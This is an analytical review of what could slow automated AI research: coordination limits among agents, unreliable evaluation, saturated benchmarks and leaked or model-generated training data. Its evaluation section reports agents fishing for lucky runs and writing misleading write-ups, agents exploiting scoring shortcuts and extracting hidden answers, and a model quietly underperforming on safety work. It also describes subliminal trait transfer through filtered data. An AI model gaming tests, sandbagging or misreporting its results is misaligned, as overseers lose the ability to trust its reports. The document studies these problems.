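Training is only one of the steps that must happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues more generally that doubling the number of research teams may not double discoveries the way a second identical factory doubles robot output, because both teams may find the same algorithm. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

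He therefore adds parallelisation technology, an input that the usual growth models leave out. It includes whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work, such as Anthropic's software for running agents as a team. Effective research is then the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current parallelisation technology can absorb.

The standard growth model allows for duplicated work through the exponent λ, but a laboratory in that model can still go as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. With Trammell's cap it can't. What happens once AI does all the research depends on how fast the cap rises:

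| Parallelisation technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The standard forecast holds |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Because of the cap, an estimate of *r* above 1 no longer shows that progress will keep accelerating, but an estimate below 1 still shows that it won't if inputs stay fixed, since the cap can only slow progress.

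Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this cap. He also expects a large one-time gain when agents replace people, since new agents can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. That gain could hide the cap for a long time. Suppose it lets a laboratory absorb ten times its current research effort. If effort then grows fourfold a year and parallelisation technology only twofold, effort reaches the cap after 3.3 years. Growth in effective research then falls from fourfold to twofold a year, and a forecaster could not have seen this coming from the first three years of data.

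Automation could speed up research in ways other than adding agents. Trammell expects individual models to get smarter and to choose research directions better. AIs doing research also won't leave to start rival companies, and in some growth models, keeping researchers from leaving helps a great deal. Copies of a model now think much more alike than human colleagues do, but developers could make them think less alike than human colleagues. Trammell illustrates the value of this variety by suggesting that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

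### Agents as pickers of low-hanging fruit

Adding agents can also stop helping because they have already found everything they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to an orchard in which people can reach every apple and agents only the lower ones. If *h* is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, the share still to be found is

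*h* × e^(−*p*−*a*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*p*).

Here *p* is the effort of people and *a* is the effort of agents, each measured as money spent multiplied by how fast that money yields improvements within reach. Only *p* appears in the second term, so more agent effort cannot reduce that term.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that one unit of spending makes *a* equal to 1 or *p* equal to 0.1:

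| Units spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 4 | 39% | 33% |
| 8 | 40% | 55% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but doubling the budget from four units to eight adds less than one percentage point for agents and 22 points for people. So even when one agent is as good as one person, two agents can be worse than two people. The best plan in this example is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents, which finds a third of all the improvements, and the rest on people.

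A better model raises *h* and brings more improvements within reach. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect progress to jump with each new model and then slow until the next, although frequent releases may make the total look smooth. If enough improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, each generation extends the next one's reach by more than the previous generation did, and the process no longer needs people.

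Some of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 the record has fallen from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, while two changes made with the help of AI saved about 1% each. In a separate project, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Today's agents can probably find larger improvements than those of early 2026 could, so the shape of the curve is a better guide than the size of these gains.

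### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. In historical data, research teams grew while the remaining ideas got harder, so these two causes of slower progress are hard to separate. In the experiment, every group would start from the same code, so differences in their progress would mostly reflect the number of agents. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the cap on progress.

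The closest result so far comes from Meta. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, entered groups of agents in 30 past machine-learning contests and gave each agent its own processor. Their scores are average percentiles among the human competitors:

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
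| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents did at least as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, so on this scale working in parallel removed nearly all of the wait. But going from four agents to eight added only 3 points at three hours and nothing measurable later. Higher scores were still possible, since eight agents running a newer Gemini model reached 83.1 after 72 hours. That fits the apple-picking model, in which a better AI model helps after more copies of the old one have stopped helping. Coordination also mattered, because eight agents that didn't share results finished with about the same score as a single agent (last row).

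Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fit a smooth formula to their scores. It predicts that going from four agents to eight adds about 4 points at 24 hours, while the measured gain was 0.6. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this gap is too small to rule out the formula. But the formula assumes that enough agents would eventually get a perfect score, so a forecaster who extrapolates from it will never predict a plateau below that.

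Larger projects are harder to compare. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents took 104 hours and about $12,000 to turn a small untuned model into one as good as its developer's finished version. We can't tell from one team of four whether eight agents would have needed half the time.

### Why groups of agents stop improving

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four on the same total budget. The four agents did better on three of the four tasks, for example by 21% on a programming contest. They did no better on the fourth, nanochat, where the task is to improve a small language model that trains for five minutes. That task is very close to the problem Trammell has in mind.

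The groups also slowed down well before the money ran out. Tan and colleagues took teams of four that had stopped improving on the programming contest and continued them in two ways. Teams that carried on as before gained 1.4%, while teams that discarded all their notes and past attempts and restarted from only their best solution gained 9.2% for about 60% of the cost. Before a fresh start, the agents' edits had shrunk from about 150 lines to 30 as their history grew. On nanochat, teams that started afresh three times beat both other set-ups by about 2%.

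A plateau is therefore weak evidence that agents have found everything they can find, because they may just be stuck on their own earlier attempts. But fresh starts have limits. On the programming contest, the first raised the average score by 11.2% and the third by only 1.7%.

Duplicate work is another cause. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They then both built the next feature too, although one of them had posted a note claiming it. In another run, with a budget of a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the last improvement came after 231 million. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Measuring research effort by tokens would count those sessions as work.

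Zhang and colleagues' remedy is an adviser agent that sees all the results and gives each worker a different experiment. The adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens, and the system got the best final result on every task they tried. Going from one worker to fifteen made the system 6.6 to 7.3 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, 8–9% of the work couldn't be divided, so no number of workers would make the system more than about 11 to 13 times faster than one worker.

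Sharing results is not always enough by itself. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs that ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than those written by agents working independently, and 1.3–33.9% less time than those written by agents that shared experience but had no roles. Because the second range has a higher maximum, sharing alone must have produced slower programs than no sharing on at least one task.

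A clear division of work may also explain why another team did succeed on nanochat. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents formed separate groups for the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimiser (the rule for updating the model). They needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took a single agent 65. From a later starting point, they found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

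A laboratory can adopt these remedies cheaply and without waiting for new hardware. A stall caused by poor coordination could so end within weeks of someone finding the right fix, although doubling the number of agents again might cause another.

### What to measure

The most direct test is to double the number of agents and measure how much faster they work. The number of processors has to double too, or the test may only detect a shortage of compute. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same score is better than comparing scores after the same time, because a group that has got further is working on harder improvements. If 10 agents take 12 days and 20 agents take 10, doubling has made the work only 1.2 times faster. The laboratory can then repeat the test with 20 agents, giving each a separate assignment. If the time drops to 7 days, poor coordination caused most of the delay.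 If it stays at 10, the agents are probably waiting for results they need, or have found all the improvements they can.

Short tests can mislead. On four large programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues' system trailed the best alternative after a quarter of the token budget but finished ahead of it.

The share of duplicate experiments helps explain a disappointing result. Suppose 50 agents run 100 experiments a week and 20% are duplicates, while 100 agents run 200 and 45% are duplicates. Doubling the agents and the compute then raises the number of different experiments by only 38%, from 80 to 110. Deliberate repeats to check a result shouldn't count as duplicates. For large numbers of experiments, software can score how similar the agents' written reasoning is. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) uses such a score and finds that similarity rises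 with the number of agents and falls when the agents differ more.

A small pilot may be enough to estimate the cap. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent agents a group of *N* is worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *c*),

where *c* is the correlation between any two agents' answers. If *c* is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and twenty are worth 4.2, and no group is ever worth more than five. In their tests, groups of up to five agents predicted the results for thirty with an average error of at most 12%. Letting agents debate made their answers more alike, while mixing different models made them less so. However, they tested mostly small models on exam-style questions, and nobody has shown that the formula works for research.

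The indicator for waiting time is the interval between model generations, split into the training run and everything else. If agents keep getting faster but the interval settles near the length of the run, waiting has become the limit. The run's share of the interval gives an earlier warning. In the 180-day example, this share doubles from a third to two thirds by the time the other work is four times faster.

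The start and end dates of a laboratory's largest training runs are much more useful for this measurement than release dates, because a company may hold a finished model back while people review it. If those runs get shorter while the laboratory's stock of processors keeps growing, its managers may be giving up some capability to get the next model sooner. That would suggest they already see waiting as the limit.

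## Testing whether unreliable evaluation is the limit

A laboratory with plenty of processors and well-coordinated agents can still progress slowly if it accepts the wrong results. A useless change that passes its test raises every measure of activity, such as experiments finished and improvements merged, but doesn't improve the next model. Evaluation becomes the bottleneck when extra ideas and experiments mostly lead the laboratory to accept more useless changes.

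### Why useless changes can outnumber helpful ones

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 help. The test passes 80% of the helpful changes (its power) and 5% of the useless ones (its false-positive rate), so 16 helpful changes and 49 useless ones pass. Only about a quarter of the accepted changes help, even though the test rejects 95% of the useless ones, because useless changes far outnumber helpful ones among the proposals.

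A second, independent test of the 65 survivors removes most of the mistakes:

| | Helpful | Useless | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Passed one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Passed two tests | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Passed three tests | 10.2 | 0.1 | 99% |

The second round takes only 6.5% as much compute as the first if it uses models of the same size. It also throws out about three of the helpful changes.

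Suppose each helpful change makes training 1% more efficient, and each useless one merged by mistake makes it 0.2% less efficient because it adds code that gets in the way of later work. Merging everything that passed one test then gains about 6% (16% from the helpful changes, less 10% from the useless ones). Merging only what passed both tests gains about 12%, so the laboratory improves twice as fast with a quarter as many changes.

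More agents can make the problem worse. Suppose they propose 10,000 changes instead of 1,000, but the best ideas run out early and only 40 help. One test now passes 32 helpful changes and 498 useless ones. Accepted changes rise eightfold while helpful ones only double, and on the assumptions above, the harm from the useless changes is three times the gain from the helpful ones. Even after a second test, only about half of the accepted changes would help.

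### Noise and lucky runs

Some false positives are plain luck, since identical runs with different random starting points end with different scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of *s*, detecting a real gain of size *d* takes about

2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)²

runs with the change and as many without it. (The 1.64 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.) A gain of one standard deviation takes 13 runs of each kind, and a gain half as large takes 50. As researchers use up the large improvements, confirming the small ones takes more and more compute. A laboratory that seems to lack processors may therefore really lack a less noisy test.

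Reporting only the best of several runs can show a gain even when the method hasn't improved. The best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. If a benchmark's standard deviation is one point, running an unchanged program ten times and reporting the best score produces an apparent gain of about 1.5 points on average. The top-scoring model may be slightly better than the others, but the method that produced it is no better, and the next run will probably score about the average.

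The same thing happens in a milder form when the candidates do differ. Suppose the true quality of ten new methods has a standard deviation of half a point, and each method is tested once with noise of one point. The winner will score about 1.7 points above the average, but only a fifth of that lead, 0.34 points, is real. A laboratory that tries ten methods once each and merges the best will therefore overestimate its progress by a factor of five, even if nobody cheats.

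### InnovationEval: a new method, and two misleading write-ups

Agents can also pick lucky runs on purpose, as Epoch AI found in InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project by itself, from finding the idea to analysing the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method for post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. Owen and Bye compared the agents' results with a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper, and each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

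Only Sol improved on the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that didn't come from the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also presented their methods as more original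 than they were. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

A reader who trusted the write-ups would have counted two successes, when there was only one small improvement, which used borrowed ideas. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using agents.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. They should have found the task easier, since they no longer needed an original idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying where the method came from, though it had searched for "SDPO" in its starting code. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, gave up after several experiments went badly, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as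 its main innovation. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble implementing the idea as well as finding it.

This is one task, and a single paper is a narrow standard. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, so the 15% may soon be out of date. The misleading write-ups will probably matter for longer, because more capable agents can make them more convincing.

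### Agents that exploit the scoring rule

Repeating a test filters out changes that passed by luck, but not changes that passed because of a flaw in the test. Suppose the 49 useless changes in the first example all passed by exploiting a weakness in how the laboratory computes the score, and the second test has the same weakness. All 49 pass again, along with 12.8 of the helpful changes, so the share of real results falls from 25% to 21%, and further rounds would lower it more.

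To measure how often agents do this, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026, *BAITBENCH*) planted an optional shortcut in each of three invented prediction tasks. In the first, each row of data belonged to a particular user or device, and the same users and devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could honestly learn how the measurements predict the answer, or it could look up the earlier answers for that user or device. In the second, the test contained near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could score above 50% except by chance. They then scored each solution on hidden data where the shortcuts didn't work.

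Across seven agents, 57.1% of runs ended in a solution that exploited the public test. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users, 72.5% on the one with near-copies, and 16.3% on the coin flips. Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62% to 38%. DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the test slightly more often after the warning. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

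These models date from early 2026, and the tasks were designed to elicit shortcuts, so 57% is not an estimate for real research. The weak effect of the instruction is more worrying, because an instruction is the easiest remedy for a laboratory to apply. Encouragingly, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in their logs in most of their exploiting runs, so someone who reads the logs has a good chance of catching the exploit.

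Some exploits are much harder to recognise than others. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates general exploits from task-specific ones. Inventing a results file or editing the grading program would be cheating on almost any task, and a checker needs no special knowledge to see it. Recognising a task-specific exploit requires knowing what honest progress on that task looks like. In one task, an image classifier has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones, and its score is its average accuracy over the classes it has met so far. A classifier that never learns the new classes has nothing to forget, and it ties with a published method. Another task rewards a simulated robot for moving well but also gives it a bonus for each step on which it stays up. A robot that only collects the bonus gets a return of about 1,000, and every number in the report is correct.

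Exploits have already made one widely used measurement of AI progress almost meaningless for a single model. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such runs:

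| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reliable |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings. The time horizon had been doubling every four months, and at that rate the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

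Errors can also be in the opposite direction. For example, OpenAI found in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Benchmarks too easy to separate new models

Even an unbiased, precise test can stop measuring progress when models become too good for it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this problem in MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. On a 100-question test with that ceiling, a model that scores 90 has three fixable mistakes left. If the next model fixes two thirds of them, the test can barely detect the improvement, because the score rises by only two points and the standard error with 100 questions is about three.

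METR's time horizon estimate becomes less precise as models improve, instead of stopping at a maximum. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It needs failures on long tasks to find the upper end of the curve, and the best models no longer fail often enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the long tasks that the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers five months of progress. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks.

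Longer tasks would fix this, but they take time to make. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $480,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford. But each attempt would take four working weeks, during which models' time horizons may grow by a quarter of a doubling, and few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs.

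In November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimated times are less reliable than measured ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons to include uncertainty about human times, and found that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The long trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's figure. This makes a temporary stall hard to identify, because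 a stall of a few months would show up in only a few models' figures.

When public benchmarks saturate, forecasters are affected before laboratories are. A laboratory tests most of its changes by how well a model predicts text or how much compute it takes to reach a given score, and those measures can still show improvement after a benchmark score reaches 93%. When an index flattens, the first thing to check is whether its tests still contain tasks that the best models fail. If they don't, the tests may be missing progress that is still happening.

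### How far cheap checks can go

There is a good case that evaluation will be a mild limit, because many improvements to training are easy to confirm by timing a program and checking that its output is still good. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. METR could measure this gain from the better model with little more than timing.

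In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, even the AI as Normal Technology group, known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, expects quick gains wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient. The group doubts that these gains will be enough to speed up AI research as a whole.

The arithmetic at the start of this section also supports the mild view, since a second test of the same size added only 6.5% to the cost. But that holds only if small tests are good enough. If the 65 survivors need a second test on a model that costs ten times as much to train, the second round costs 65% as much as the first. If the model costs a hundred times as much, the second round costs 6.5 times as much as the first. Confirmation is then the largest item in the research budget, and the laboratory will be tempted to skip it.

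Automated checking might reduce the human effort needed for evaluation. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built a judge that writes its own marking scheme for each attempt to replicate a paper, and found that its marks had little noise and agreed with human assessments. A 27-billion-parameter agent trained on those marks outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not trained on. This is good evidence for automated checking when work can be compared with a finished paper, but new research has no such paper.

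The judges in BaitBench also did well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of the runs, and a third model from another company mostly agreed with both. But their job was unusually easy, because they could see each solution's score on the hidden data and Prasad and colleagues knew in advance what the exploit would be. Even so, the two judges differed on the coin-flip task, where one found exploits in 11.7% of the runs and the other in 21%.

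AI systems have a worse record on judgement that goes beyond a score. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 study of papers written by agents, warns that its automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations as part of its November update, and that its staff considered none of them useful. A laboratory whose benchmarks have run out can't yet rely on its agents to replace them.

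AI as Normal Technology's own study gives more mixed evidence. It gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to answer them. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, though they knew that an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. The agents' own automated reviews had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Better checking alone would therefore not have made either paper acceptable.

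In the example with 16 helpful changes and 49 exploits, suppose an automated judge rejects 90% of the exploits and wrongly rejects 5% of the helpful changes. It then accepts 15.2 helpful changes and 4.9 exploits, so 76% of the accepted results are real. If the next generation of agents finds exploits that the judge misses half the time, the share drops to 38%, even though the judge has not changed. A laboratory could therefore enter an evaluation bottleneck when a new model is released and leave it a few weeks later when somebody repairs the judge.

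On the whole, the mild view fits the present situation better. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is based on the models the research produces, which useless changes should not improve, so bad evaluation can't be cancelling most of the gains. But the estimate also rests partly on benchmarks, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A serious stall is more likely in research where recognising a good result takes a large run or an expert's opinion, and would become more likely still if the easily verified efficiency gains began to run out.

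### What to measure

The share of accepted results that replicate is the most direct indicator. A laboratory can draw a random sample of last month's accepted changes and test each again with fresh runs. With 80% power and 5% false positives, the replication rate *R* gives the share that are real:

share real = (*R* − 0.05) / 0.75.

A replication rate of 50% means that 60% of the accepted results are real. If all of them were real, only 80% would replicate, so a rate of 75% is not a concern. With 40 results in the sample, the rate has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 25% from 80% but too large to detect a small decline. The sample has to be random, because people tend to recheck results they already doubt. The retest should also use a different grader where possible, because results that exploit the original grader will pass it every time.

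Exploits are easier to detect from the gap between the score that agents optimise and their score on data they never see. In BaitBench, the median gap in accuracy was 25 percentage points for exploiting runs and half a point for non-exploiting runs. A small gap is normal, since about 70% of the non-exploiting runs also did slightly worse on the hidden data, but a gap that widens from month to month is a warning sign. Each score that agents see on the hidden data reveals a little about the answers, so a laboratory that reports this score after every experiment will slowly turn the hidden test into another test that agents can optimise for.

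Tracking how many hours people spend checking each result shows whether they can keep up. METR reports that the roughly 1,000 runs in its time-horizon evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and partly because several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating. The AI as Normal Technology team spent over 100 hours on the logs of its two rejected papers, but it was trying to understand the failures, which takes longer than an ordinary review.

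Dividing review hours by the number of real results makes the figure more informative. If each accepted change takes a person four hours to check, the 65 changes that passed one test take 260 hours, or about 16 hours for each of the 16 that are real. After an automated second test, only 15 changes reach a person, and the time falls to about 5 hours per real change. Hours can also fall because tired reviewers have started approving changes without checking them properly, but then the replication rate will fall too. This measure doesn't cover code that passes its tests but that nobody can merge, which takes up reviewers' time for other reasons.

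The last indicator is the share of a gain that remains at larger scale. Suppose ten changes each appeared to give a 2% gain on a small model, 20% in total, but together they give 8% on a model ten times the size. The laboratory could have selected lucky runs, or the ideas could work only on small models. Repeating the small runs shows which explanation is right. If the ten changes now gain only 8% on the small model as well, the rest was luck, and more repeats at small scale will solve the problem with little compute. If they still gain 20% there, the small test doesn't reliably predict gains on larger models, and the laboratory needs larger experiments.

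Outsiders can see little of this, but they can compare a model's score on a capability index with its performance on new work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. One such result shows only that there is a gap between index scores and performance on these tasks. If the index keeps rising while later models do no better on the same tasks, laboratories are probably improving what their tests measure faster than their models' ability to do real work.

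## Testing whether the origin and quality of data are the limit

A model can score well on an index but do badly on new work because the index's questions were in its training data. Ruling this out requires good data provenance, which is a record of where each piece of data came from, who or what made it, and how a laboratory has used it since.

The research loop needs such records at several points. A laboratory first trains a model on a huge body of text and code, much of it from the public web. It then buys or builds automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning. Older models write a growing share of both. The laboratory also reserves some questions as tests, which work only if they stay out of the training data. Outsiders rarely see the records. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, notes that developers often conceal their training data, partly for business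 reasons.

### Leaked test questions

Suppose a model would answer 60% of a test's questions correctly without having seen them. If 10% of the questions have leaked into its training data, and it gets 95% of those right, its score is

0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5.

If the next model is no better but 20% of the questions were in its training data, it scores 67, and the test shows 3.5 points of progress that didn't happen. Leaks can also hide real progress. Suppose the laboratory cleans its data and then trains a model whose true score is 63. This model is three points better than the first one but scores half a point lower, so a forecaster would mistake the improvement for a stall.

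Something like this happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

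By September the top score was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. The best model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks to reach that score. Some of those passes may be good guesses about what the tests required, but many probably came from memory. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the task never mentioned but that appeared in a later release of the software. The scores are therefore poor evidence that progress stalled during the slow climb to 81% or recovered with the later rise to 97%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but an audit has since found leaked solutions there too.

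The problem is easier to see in newer models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, which have had only their first, general phase of training. They gave the models questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after each answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, in one case including a typo from the original. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding test HumanEval and 80% of the maths test GSM8K. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

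Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions honestly. (In the example above, it would turn a true score of 60 into 54.) Their figures also allow a milder correction, which leaves the leaked questions out altogether:

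| ERNIE's score on | As reported | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 |

Under the milder correction, the leaks added only a few points. That correction is probably too lenient, since a model can remember a question without reproducing it word for word. Only six HumanEval questions remain, and we can't tell from these scores whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four models.

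Agents can also pick up a test's hidden grading rules. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, stated rules it had never received on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when they slightly changed the requirements of familiar coding tasks. A drop of that size suggests that much of the original score came from familiarity with the tasks, though the changed tasks may be a little harder.

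### Training on model output

The best-known warning about training on generated data comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a series of models, each entirely on the output of the one before. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), they followed the models for five to ten generations and found that rare content disappeared. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

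A simple calculation shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a particular fact, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous model, which repeats the fact at the same rate it saw it. Random sampling alone gives the fact a 37% chance of disappearing within one generation, 73% within five, and 84% within ten. Later models cannot recover a lost fact from generated text, but it can reappear if real documents are added in every generation.

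Laboratories have real data to mix with generated data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* tested mixtures with up to 50% generated data over one to three rounds, and performance held up when the share was 10–20%. Keeping all earlier data instead of replacing it also prevents collapse, though *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that this alone doesn't make each model better than the last. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, mixing in generated data leaves an error that never fully goes away. Language models are very different from linear regression, so it is unclear how large any lasting error would be in practice.

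The other common remedy is to check the generated data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong labeller supplies a verified answer to every new example, and each new model starts from the same base and trains on all the verified data so far. Precautions like these make collapse an unlikely cause of a sudden stall. Collapse would more probably look like diminishing returns.

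### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking each training example for errors can miss traits that one model passes to another through its data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that hinted at the animal, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the teacher's favourite animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it also worked for harmful behaviour and through computer code.

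van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, because in the one case they tested, a simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But the effect varied widely, and one of their three models, Ministral, showed almost none.

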